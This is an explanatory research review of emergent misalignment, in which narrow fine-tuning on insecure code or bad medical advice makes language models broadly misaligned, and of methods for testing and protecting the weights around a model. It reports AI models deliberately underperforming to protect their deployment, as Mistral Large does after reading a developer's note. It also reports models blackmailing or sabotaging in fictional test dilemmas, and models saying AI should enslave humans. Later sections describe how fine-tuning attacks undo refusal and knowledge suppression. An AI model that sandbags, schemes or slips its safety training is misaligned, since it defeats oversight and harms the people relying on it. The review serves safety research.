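Fine-tuning a language model on one kind of bad answer can make it give many other kinds of bad answers. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of these answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions, while the rate for the newer GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning was about 50%. Fine-tuning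 on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the fine-tuned GPT-4o's rate was only 6% on a broader set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusal. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned.

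The training examples cover only code, so they don't determine how the model behaves on other tasks. A model could fit them by writing insecure code and answering everything else as before, or by misbehaving everywhere.

### Two models from the same bad advice

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared these two outcomes directly in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, the closest test of whether equally good nearby weights behave differently. They trained on bad medical advice, which produces broad misalignment more reliably than insecure code. Ordinary fine-tuning of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on 6,000 examples produced the general solution, a model that gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

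A narrow solution, which gives bad advice only on medical questions, was harder to get. The researchers first mixed in good advice on other subjects, but the model became broadly misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. At a ratio of 1 to 12, the broad misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

What worked was a penalty on changes in behavior elsewhere:

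total loss = L(θ, bad medical advice) + λ · KL(θ₀, θ; other subjects)

The second term is the KL divergence between the original model θ₀ and the current one, measured on good and bad answers about other subjects, such as finance. A large λ heavily penalizes any broad change, so training must produce a change that affects medical answers and little else. The resulting models gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

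The penalty's effect depends on which text it is measured on. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) measured it on the harmful training examples. This also prevented broad misalignment, but it kept the model from learning the narrow behavior, because any move toward the bad answers raised the penalty.

A weak penalty could hide the broad misalignment without removing it. With a smaller λ, some models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the weight changes from fine-tuning. These models therefore lay on a straight line between the original model and a broadly misaligned one. For their comparison, Soligo and colleagues used only narrow solutions that stayed narrow when scaled up.

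### Is the general solution a better fit?

The researchers trained a narrow and a general version in three ways, each time changing only layer 24 of the model's 48 layers. The smallest change was a steering vector, a single list of 5,120 numbers that they added to the layer's activations on every input. The other two were LoRA updates of rank 1 and rank 32, where the rank is the number of independent directions in the added matrix. They then compared the versions on four properties:

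| Property | How they measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Loss on the bad medical advice, with each change scaled to its best size | Lower for the general solution |
| Size of the change | The size at which the loss is lowest | Usually larger for the narrow solution |
| Tolerance to noise | Rise in loss after adding noise to the change | Faster rise for the narrow solution |
| Effect on pretraining text | Change in the model's predictions, for a given size of change | Larger for the general solution |

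The general solution had lower loss and tolerated noise better in all three setups. It also moved the model's output probabilities about twice as far from the original model's, measured by KL divergence, even on medical questions.

If the two losses were equal, the data would leave the choice between the solutions open. If the general solution's loss is lower, training prefers it partly because it fits better. A small example shows how training could prefer the general solution even with equal losses. Suppose a model's tendency to give bad advice is

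3a + bm

where a and b are weights that start at zero, and m is 1 on medical questions and 0 on all others. The weight a has a strong effect everywhere, while b has a weaker effect on medical questions only. If the training data call for a value of 1 on medical questions, any weights with 3a + b = 1 fit exactly. The narrow solution (0, 1) has size 1. Gradient descent from zero moves along the direction (3, 1) and stops at (0.3, 0.1), which has size 0.32. On other subjects, the tendency is then 0.9. Both solutions have zero loss, and training reaches the general one only because it is closer.

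In this example, a model at the narrow solution would stay there once the penalty was removed, because the medical loss has no slope at that point. But when Soligo and colleagues removed the penalty and kept training real models, both the steering vector and the LoRA updates returned to the general solution. Weight decay could cause this by favoring smaller changes, but a simpler explanation, suggested by the measured losses, is that the loss slopes down toward the general solution.

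So the two solutions do not fit the data equally well, and a strict enough loss threshold would exclude the narrow one. Their behavior on medical questions is much closer. The general solution gives bad advice on about 60% of them, and the narrow one on up to 65%.

The noise test is also less independent of the size comparison than it may seem. It replaces a change x by

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

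where y is random and perpendicular to x. If y has the same length as x, a larger change also receives more noise. In the small example with ε = 0.1, the narrow solution's output on medical questions becomes either 1.295 or 0.695, depending on the direction of y, while the general solution's stays at 0.995. The narrow solution is less stable here even though it fits perfectly, so poor tolerance to noise doesn't by itself mean a poor fit.

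### Does a low-loss path join the two solutions?

There is probably no high loss barrier along the path that training took from the narrow solution back to the general one, because training tends to lower the loss. This is only partial evidence that a low-loss path connects the two solutions, since large training steps can jump over a thin barrier.

When the researchers added the penalty to a model that had already learned the general solution, the model eventually learned the narrow one instead. The medical loss may have risen during this training, since the model also had to reduce the penalty.

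Neither result shows whether the loss stays low on the straight line between the solutions. One could easily test this for steering vectors by measuring the medical loss of weighted averages of the two vectors. For LoRA, the choice of what to average matters because the average of two rank-1 matrices usually has rank 2. The straight line in the full weight space therefore passes through changes that rank-1 training could not have produced.

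### Why would misbehaving everywhere cost less?

One suggestion is that a narrow solution needs a condition, such as "if the question is medical", and pays heavily whenever the condition fails to apply. The training loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives it, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many small gains. Suppose a general model gives the decisive word of each bad answer a probability of 0.7. A narrow model gives it 0.8 when it recognizes a medical question, but only 0.001 when it doesn't. If it misses 5% of the questions, the average losses are

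general: −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36

narrow: −0.95 · ln 0.8 − 0.05 · ln 0.001 ≈ 0.56

The narrow model has the higher average probability, 0.76, but also the higher loss. With these numbers, its loss is higher whenever it misses more than 2% of the questions.

Language models recognize medical questions easily, but they may still lack a usable condition for them at the layer that training changes. With such a condition, a model in doubt could treat a question as medical, which would cause a few errors on borderline questions but not sexist remarks or talk of AI superiority. A steering vector adds the same numbers on every input, so it can be narrow only if later layers respond to it differently on medical questions. A LoRA update can vary with the input, which should make a condition easier to build. If misfiring conditions were the main cause, the loss gap should therefore shrink as the rank increases.

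Another possible reason is that the model already contains a general direction for misbehavior, which fine-tuning only has to strengthen. In a 2025 talk, Soligo and colleagues reported that directions extracted from models trained on different harmful datasets had a cosine similarity above 0.8. Removing one such direction from the activations realigned models trained on the other datasets too.

Nadaf looked for such a structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model identical answers after two different system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and recorded how its activations differed. The main directions of difference had an average overlap of 0.51 across four subject areas, compared with less than 0.001 expected by chance. Adding these directions to the original model's activations produced up to 45.4% misaligned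 answers. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model then also failed to learn the narrow bad behavior.

Nadaf also measured how the original model's loss curves along the weight changes from three models fine-tuned on harmful advice. The loss rose quadratically, with about seven times the total curvature of comparable random directions. These directions should be flat if broad misalignment were free to vary because the model's existing loss hardly depended on it. The high curvature fits Soligo and colleagues' finding that the general solution has a large effect on pretraining text.

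Steep directions can still lead to large changes in untested behavior. By the tolerance formula from the second section, a direction with seven times the curvature of another allows a larger change in an untested output if that output is over √7 ≈ 2.6 times as sensitive to it as to the other direction. Even a small step along the steeper direction may then change the model's behavior. However, Nadaf's measurements come from a single model, and directions in its activations are not the same as directions in its weights.

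*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) offers some indirect support for shared structure. In an artificial set of six tasks, misalignment learned in one subject area spread further to others when the original model was good at the task. One explanation is that a model uses the same computation in every area for a task it has learned well, so fine-tuning that alters this computation in one area also affects the others.

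None of this yet explains why pretraining produces such a general direction. Soligo and colleagues say that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they have not tested whether the measures can predict how a model will generalize from a new dataset.

### Does a restricted update make it worse?

If a general solution takes a smaller change to the weights because the model can reuse an existing direction, fine-tuning with little capacity for new skills should favor it. Cundy (2025) tested this in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code with 18 LoRA ranks from 2 to 512, using three seeds for each. Loss on new examples of insecure code fell steadily as the rank rose, but broad misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50 and then declined. Cundy's explanation is that very small updates can't teach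 the model much, medium ones strengthen an existing persona, and large ones let the model learn the coding task separately.

The evidence for this peak is weak. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, most of the effect came from two questions, and other questions showed different patterns. Some misalignment remained at the highest ranks, where the theory predicts little. Above rank 192, Cundy also had to round the model's weights to 4 bits to fit the model into memory, so those runs differed from the others in precision as well as rank.

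*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) found a larger effect in the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. After training on insecure code, the share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 5.1% at rank 32, 1.3% at rank 64, and about 0.3% when all the weights were trained. The share did not peak at a medium rank, and models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed little misalignment at any rank.

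However, training all the weights on bad medical advice still produced about 22% misaligned answers. Restricted updates may therefore explain some of the broad misalignment from insecure code, but they can't be the main reason that training on bad medical advice causes it. Ordinary training doesn't find a narrow solution even when all the weights can change, which leaves ample room for one.

### Twenty-nine learning schedules

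A developer might hope to reach a narrower solution by changing only how training proceeds. In the ICML workshop study *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA on risky financial advice under 29 learning schedules, which set how the size of the training steps changes over time. Some schedules reduced the step size smoothly, and others repeatedly raised and lowered it, which might move the weights from one low-loss area to another.

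They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better alignment on general questions. The largest advantage in any such pair, on a scale from 0 to 100, depended heavily on how many questions they used:

| Test questions | Number | Largest alignment advantage at lower training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the original research | 24 | 16.1 points |
| Everyday user questions | 200 | 4.1 points |
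| Questions that test for harmful answers | 320 | 1.5 points |

Picking the largest of many differences exaggerates the effect, especially on a small test. When the researchers drew samples of 24 from the other two sets, the largest advantage was also much bigger than in the full sets. The 16-point difference is therefore poor evidence of a better solution.

The runs that learned the financial advice best, with the lowest training loss, were usually the most misaligned. On the 320 questions, the correlation between training loss and alignment was 0.84. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues' finding that the narrow solution fits slightly worse than the general one, or at least no better.

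The schedules didn't find a narrow solution, but training with a KL penalty did, so one exists. Zhang and colleagues say that all their schedule runs may have ended in the same minimum, and runs with the same learning rate had very similar loss curves. The KL penalty rewards normal behavior on other subjects, while a schedule only changes the route through weight space.

Small features of the data, such as answer length, can also affect how far bad behavior seems to spread. In *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on risky financial advice returned to normal after only 40 examples of good advice, and then seemed to resist a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

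### When good behavior stays narrow

Training on good behavior can have the opposite problem of improving only what the developer tests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. The tests were fictional dilemmas in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it misbehaved in 22% of them.

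The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the test, with example answers in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training on these dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations.

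Another dataset contained conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Training on 3 million tokens of it improved the test result as much as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test. The model trained on the advice also did better in a broad audit than the models trained on those dilemmas. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

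Two models can therefore score about equally well on a safety test and behave differently elsewhere. This is a risk for a developer who trains directly on the test, because the score improves while the wider problem remains. The result is weaker evidence about a low-loss neighborhood, because the two models learned from different data and Kutasov and colleagues did not report the distance between the models' weights.

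The contrast with bad medical advice also shows that fine-tuning doesn't always favor the general solution. One possible reason is that a model can learn to decline a familiar kind of temptation without changing how it weighs ethical reasons, whereas giving advice on many dilemmas lets it practice weighing them. Kutasov and colleagues favor a similar explanation but don't claim to know the mechanism.

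Earlier training can also determine which generalization a model learns from fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning, in which they trained models on documents about how an AI model should behave. Two models given identical fine-tuning afterward could end up with different values, depending on which documents were used in that stage. The fine-tuning examples were compatible with both sets of values, so the difference came from the weights at which fine-tuning began.

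## Can developers test or improve the region around a model?

A safety test normally covers one setting of the weights. To learn about nearby settings, a developer can add noise to the weights or fine-tune the model, then repeat the test. Developers have also tried to make the neighborhood safer by training with noisy weights or limiting where fine-tuning can move the weights. These methods catch or prevent many failures, but none covers every nearby change large enough to matter in practice.

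### Adding noise to reveal hidden ability

A developer can check for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, on tests of dangerous skills by adding Gaussian noise to a model's weights. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) use this method in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. Noise usually lowers an ordinary model's score. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt whatever holds the score down before it damages the underlying ability, in which case the score rises.

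The researchers tried 100 noise levels, up to a standard deviation of 0.01 for each weight, and repeated the whole series five times. They then calculated an improvement ratio:

φ = (highest score with noise) / (score without noise)

They produced sandbagging in several ways. Some models had a prompt that told them to answer wrongly. Others were "password-locked", meaning that earlier fine-tuning had taught them to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights, received no instruction to underperform, but it read a developer's note saying that a high score would prevent its deployment. The table gives some of the results:

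| Model and test | Cause of underperformance | Ratio, ordinary model | Ratio, sandbagging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Prompt | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | Prompt | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B, math word problems | Prompt | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, math word problems | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, math word problems | Developer's note | 1.08 | 1.52 |

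The sandbagging version had the higher ratio in every comparison. A single series of noise levels was often enough to show the difference, giving the sandbagging version a ratio above the ordinary model's highest 61% of the time for Llama-3-8B and every time for a password-locked Mistral model. A small classifier given only the ratios detected sandbagging with 96.2% accuracy in models it had not trained on, and most of its errors were on Phi-3-small.

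The largest ratio in the table is weaker evidence of hidden ability than it looks. A score can't exceed 100%, so Phi-3-medium must have started below 10%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so noise could have more than doubled the score just by disrupting the instruction to answer wrongly. The fivefold rise in the password-locked DeepSeek model is more convincing, because guessing rarely solves a math word problem.

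Mistral Large is the most realistic case. It solved 20 of 30 problems without noise, and two noisy copies solved all 30. In its written reasoning, the original model explained that it would answer incorrectly to protect its deployment, while the noisy copies did not mention the note. This is only one case. Tice and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would detect sandbagging that arises during a model's main training. They also expect it to work less well on harder tasks, where noise may destroy the model's ability as quickly as it disrupts the sandbagging.

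The method can also produce false alarms. It assumes that noise almost never improves an ordinary model by much, but there were exceptions in the experiments on neural thickets. In one, a guided search more than doubled an ordinary Qwen model's score on an arithmetic game. That search was more thorough than five series of random noise, but a tester who tries more noisy copies is also more likely to find one that scores much better by chance. The gap between ordinary and sandbagging models is already narrow for Llama-3-8B, where an ordinary model reached 1.14 on one test and a sandbagging model reached only 1.18 on another.

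### Equal refusal, different response to training

Two models can refuse almost every harmful request and still differ in how easily further training makes them comply. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, created such pairs from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models. One member of each pair received only safety training, on 1,000 examples. The other first trained on 1,000 harmful examples, then received the same safety training. The researchers then fine-tuned both on the same new series of harmful examples and measured how many of 320 harmful requests they answered. Each cell gives the model with only safety training first and the previously exposed model second, averaged over three runs:

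| Size | Attack success before | After 200 harmful examples | After 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 0.2%, 0.4% | 18.5%, 25.4% | 22.9%, 30.1% |
| 4 billion | 0.2%, 0.0% | 32.9%, 44.8% | 43.6%, 43.4% |
| 7 billion | 0.1%, 0.0% | 43.3%, 47.3% | 49.5%, 54.4% |

A refusal test before the new training could not have distinguished the two models in any pair. After the training, the two models differed clearly at the smaller sizes, but at the largest size the four-point gap after 200 examples was smaller than the variation between runs. The earlier exposure also had a modest effect compared with the new harmful data, which broke refusal in both models.

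Yang and colleagues wanted to detect the difference without running the harmful training. Their probe takes a model's activations partway through the network while the model refuses a request. It uses a linear map, estimated separately for each layer, to approximate how those activations affect the last layer, then converts the result into the 20 most likely words. A second AI model classifies whether each word names a harmful goal or a means to one, without information about which network produced it. During one refusal, for example, the probe found "phishing", and the model used that word in a harmful answer after training on 200 harmful examples.

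Previously exposed models had more such words on average at all three sizes, but the difference was small, at most about 0.11 words out of 20 over the middle and later layers. For some subjects, including computer crime in the largest model, the previously exposed models had fewer. The difference also disappeared in the smallest model when the researchers left out the linear map. Yang and colleagues could measure such a small difference because they had a matched twin for every model. A developer with a single model has no twin for comparison, so it would be hard to tell whether the model's count was high.

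### Fine-tuning as a test of worst behavior

Testing a model with prompts can reveal a harmful capability but can't rule one out. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators also change the model itself. If someone may later fine-tune the model, it makes sense to test it under more severe changes than it is expected to face.

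They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used eight published methods to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology. Five of their 11 attacks on the resulting models changed only the prompt, and the other six changed the activations or the weights, for example by fine-tuning on biology papers. They measured recovered knowledge with multiple-choice questions on which guessing gives about 25% accuracy.

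Representation rerouting, the method that best balanced suppression with general ability, lowered the score from 70% to 26%. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28%, but the best attack that changed the model raised it to 66%. An evaluator who used only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was almost gone. Fine-tuning could undo the leading suppression methods within 16 steps.

Fine-tuning may also indicate how much knowledge future prompt attacks could recover. Across the suppressed models, those that recovered more knowledge under fine-tuning also tended to recover more under the best prompt attack, and fine-tuning usually recovered more than the prompts did. Che and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning as a conservative estimate of what new prompt attacks could achieve. The estimate isn't a strict upper limit, because on the original Llama model, which had nothing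 suppressed, the best prompt attack reached 75% and the best change to the model only 71%.

A less drastic test moves the weights in the direction that training on a particular dataset would push them. Chen and colleagues calculated this direction from the gradient for the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment, then moved Qwen2.5-7B along it by increasing amounts. Refusal failed after a much smaller move than along the direction for secure code, while general knowledge withstood moves of about the same size along either direction. A developer could run the same comparison before accepting a customer's data.

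Chen and colleagues present this as an explanation of emergent misalignment, but the test measured refusal, and models trained on insecure code usually still refuse harmful requests. The gradient at the starting point can also differ from the direction training eventually takes.

### How large a change can a proof cover?

All of these tests sample particular changes. Chen and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for every change of a given size, including the worst one. It applies to a model's average score under noise rather than to the model itself. Let S(θ) be a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of harmful requests that a model with weights θ refuses. The averaged score is

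S̄(θ) = E[S(θ + ε)]

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ for each weight. If someone moves the weights from θ to θ′, then

S̄(θ′) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(S̄(θ)) − ‖θ′ − θ‖/σ)

with Φ again the cumulative normal distribution.

The proof depends on how much the cloud of noisy copies of θ overlaps with the cloud of noisy copies of θ′. If the centers, θ and θ′, are much closer together than σ, the clouds overlap almost completely, so a behavior that is common in one can't be rare in the other. In the worst case, all the unsafe copies lie beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the move from θ to θ′. If 90% of the copies of θ are safe, this boundary is 1.28σ from θ. Moving the center toward the boundary reduces the safe share exactly according to the formula.

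For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues showed that the averaged safety score is at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a guaranteed score of 0.83 after the weights move by 0.001, 0.61 after 0.003 and only 0.02 after 0.01, so they list 0.01 as the edge of the guaranteed region. The smallest fine-tuning run they measured, ten steps on harmful requests, moved the weights by 0.071. Qwen's base and chat versions are about 26 apart. They acknowledge that the bound therefore covers none of the fine-tuning they examined.

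The guaranteed distance is far shorter than the noise vector, because the proof must cover a worst-case change whose whole length lies in one direction.

More noise would extend the guarantee only if the model still worked with that noise added. σ would have to be about 0.055 to guarantee that at least half the answers stay safe after a move of 0.071, starting from an averaged score of 0.9. That is 18 times the level Chen and colleagues used, and the model's coding score had already fallen to zero at 0.006. The guarantee also applies only if whoever runs the fine-tuned model adds the noise. A company could do this on its own servers, but people who download the weights can leave it out.

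### Training with noisy weights

A developer can make a model tolerate more noise by adding noise during training. At each step, Chen and colleagues' method adds fresh Gaussian noise to the weights, calculates the gradient at the noisy point, and applies it to the original weights. The training loss is thus an average over the neighborhood:

L(θ) = −E[log p(x | θ + ε)]

The researchers pretrained a second copy of the small language model from the first section with noise of σ = 0.01. Its loss on web text was 0.03 higher than the ordinary copy's and its score on a commonsense test was 2.2 points lower, though some other scores were better. Fine-tuning on everyday instructions then raised its loss on web text by 0.40, compared with 0.55 for the ordinary copy. In a separate comparison, the noise-trained model learned the new instructions almost as quickly as the ordinary one, so slower learning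 alone doesn't explain why it kept more of its old abilities.

Chen and colleagues conclude that tolerance to random noise directly predicts how much a model forgets under fine-tuning. Their own comparison with another method, sharpness-aware minimization, complicates this. That method estimates the small change that raises the loss most, and trains the model to withstand it, at twice the computation per step. The table gives the loss on the original web text after further training on a different web collection had moved the weights a moderate or a large distance:

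| Pretraining method | Before | Moderate distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.05 | 6.26 | 8.53 |
| Sharpness-aware | 3.08 | 3.59 | 8.26 |
| Noisy weights | 3.11 | 3.84 | 6.69 |

At the moderate distance, the sharpness-aware model had forgotten less than the noise-trained one, although the noise-trained model tolerated random noise of the corresponding size slightly better. So robustness to random noise helps a great deal but doesn't fully determine how well a model withstands training. These experiments measured text prediction, so we don't yet know whether noisy pretraining protects refusal in a large chat model.

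### Keeping fine-tuning inside the safe region

Other methods control fine-tuning rather than changing pretraining. Connectivity-based fine-tuning, described earlier, pushes a model away from an unwanted mechanism. The methods below try to keep or restore refusal, a mechanism developers want.

**AsFT** penalizes movement in directions that its designers consider dangerous. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, subtract the weights of a model's base version from those of its safety-trained version. They call the result the alignment direction. Fine-tuning then minimizes

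task loss + λ‖Δ⊥‖²

where Δ⊥ is the part of the weight change perpendicular to the alignment direction. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to classify news articles, with between 0% and 20% harmful examples mixed into the data. On average, the share of harmful answers afterward was 4.1%, compared with 21.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on the news task was 83.8% and 83.3% respectively, so the protection had no measurable cost there. It was less complete for Llama-3-8B, which still gave 15.2% harmful answers, down from 73.6%.

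The geometric explanation for AsFT is less convincing than these results. In the AsFT paper, harmful fine-tuning moves the weights almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0006. But the random directions along which refusal survives are nearly perpendicular to it too, so being perpendicular can't be what makes a change dangerous. The penalty may work partly because it restricts movement in general, including in the few harmful directions.

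AsFT also needs the base version's weights, which developers don't always publish. A variant that instead estimates the harmful directions from harmful examples lowered the average share of harmful answers only from 14.8% to 9.0%.

**Curvature-aware restoration** repairs a model after fine-tuning. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, look for a weight change that makes harmful answers less likely but barely raises the loss on the customer's task. They use

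Δ = H⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and H is the Hessian of the task loss. Multiplying by H⁻¹ lengthens the step where the task loss is flat and shortens it where the task loss is steep. The tolerance formula in the second section also relies on H⁻¹g, and here the researchers use the freedom it describes to bring refusal back. They work only with LoRA weights and estimate H⁻¹ from recent gradients, because the exact matrix would be far too large.

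On Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on everyday instructions raised the share of harmful answers from 1.4% to 25.5%. The repair lowered it to 3.0%, while the task loss rose from 1.2 to 1.3. The fine-tuned and repaired models therefore perform the task about equally well but differ greatly in refusal. The repair also widened the safe region. In Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the VISAGE score, which averages safety over nearby models made by adding noise to the weights, from 21.1 to 56.1.

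The restored refusal is still shallow. When Bach and colleagues started Llama's answers with four words that weren't part of a refusal, 63.0% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 78.4% before the repair and 47.4% in the original model.

**RefusalGuard**, by Asif and Amiri, freezes the original weights and learns small edits to the activations instead. It first identifies a few activation directions linked to refusal. During fine-tuning, it penalizes the part of each edit that lies along those directions and leaves the rest free to learn the task.

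After training on ten harmful examples, attack success rates on three benchmarks were at most 3.0% with RefusalGuard, compared with 67.5% to 75.0% with LoRA. RefusalGuard also lowered task accuracy the most of the three methods. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on math word problems was 67% with RefusalGuard and 76% with LoRA.

In the same experiments, between 21% and 35% of the RefusalGuard models' answers received the highest harmfulness rating, even though the main attack success rate, which is the share of requests the models did not refuse, was at most 3.0%. Some answers may have contained both a refusal and harmful content, or the judge may have made mistakes. Either way, the 3.0% figure may understate the remaining danger.

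| Method | When it acts | Harmful answers, ordinary fine-tuning and with the method | Task result, ordinary fine-tuning and with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AsFT | During fine-tuning | 21.5%, 4.1% | News accuracy 83.3%, 83.8% |
| Curvature-aware restoration | After fine-tuning | 25.5%, 3.0% | Task loss 1.2, 1.3 |
| RefusalGuard | During fine-tuning, on activations only | 70.5%, 0.9% | Math accuracy 76%, 67% |

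The rows don't show how the methods rank, because the models, training data and tests of harm all differ. The people who invented each method also ran its experiments.

### Safeguards meant to withstand an attacker

AsFT, curvature-aware restoration and RefusalGuard help a company that wants the models it fine-tunes for customers to stay safe. But an attacker who has the weights can fine-tune without the penalty or skip the repair, so some researchers have tried to build the protection into the weights before release. RepNoise removes information about harmful content from a model's activations, so that fine-tuning has less to recover. TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, aiming to keep its loss on harmful data high even after an attack.

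Both were among the eight methods that Che and colleagues tested on hazardous biology. The table gives the share of correct answers to the biology questions and a separate rating of general conversation, where 1 is the best:

| Method | Before attacks | After the best prompt attack | After the best change to the model | Conversation rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
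| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |

Changes to the model restored almost nine-tenths of the score that RepNoise had removed. TAR resisted such changes much better, but the model's conversation rating fell from 0.78 to 0.12, and it often struggled to write fluently. This general damage may explain part of TAR's resistance. None of the eight methods kept the biology score below 36% while leaving a usable model.

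Domenic Rosati, the first author of RepNoise, took part in these tests, which if anything makes the negative result for RepNoise more credible. The tests were independent of TAR's developers. They concern suppressed knowledge, which may be harder or easier to protect than refusal. The results also depend on which versions Che and colleagues selected, and other settings might balance resistance and fluency better.

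### Changes that no test reaches

Random tests can miss a rare dangerous direction, as the calculation with 44 random directions showed. A worst-case search can find rare directions, but only if the optimizer can reach them. Most searches follow the gradient, which depends on the model's behavior very close to the current weights. Suppose that a harmful behavior depends on a single weight w, and that its strength is

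exp(−(w − 1)² / (2 × 0.01²))

The behavior is at full strength at w = 1 and almost absent more than 0.05 away. At w = 0, the slope is so small that a computer would round it to zero, so a gradient search starting there has no direction to follow, even though the harmful setting is only 1 away. Real networks are rarely this extreme, but a failed search always reflects the search method as well as the model. TAR's score of 36%, for example, is the most that Che and colleagues' attacks recovered, and a stronger attack might recover more.

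A search is also limited to the behavior the tester chose to measure. An optimizer searching for weights that stop the model from refusing blunt requests isn't directed toward weights that make it give subtly bad medical advice. Fine-tuning on suitable examples can often bring out a hidden ability, including in password-locked models, but the tester has to know what to train for. Adding noise to the weights doesn't require such examples, though the tester still needs a benchmark that would detect the change.

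Someone can also deliberately build a model that behaves well until small edits to its weights change its behavior. Tests done before the edits are poor evidence about the model that people will eventually use. Chen and colleagues' bound would cover even a planted change, because it makes no assumption about how the weights were produced. However, it applies only within a distance of about 0.01 and only to a model that runs with noise.
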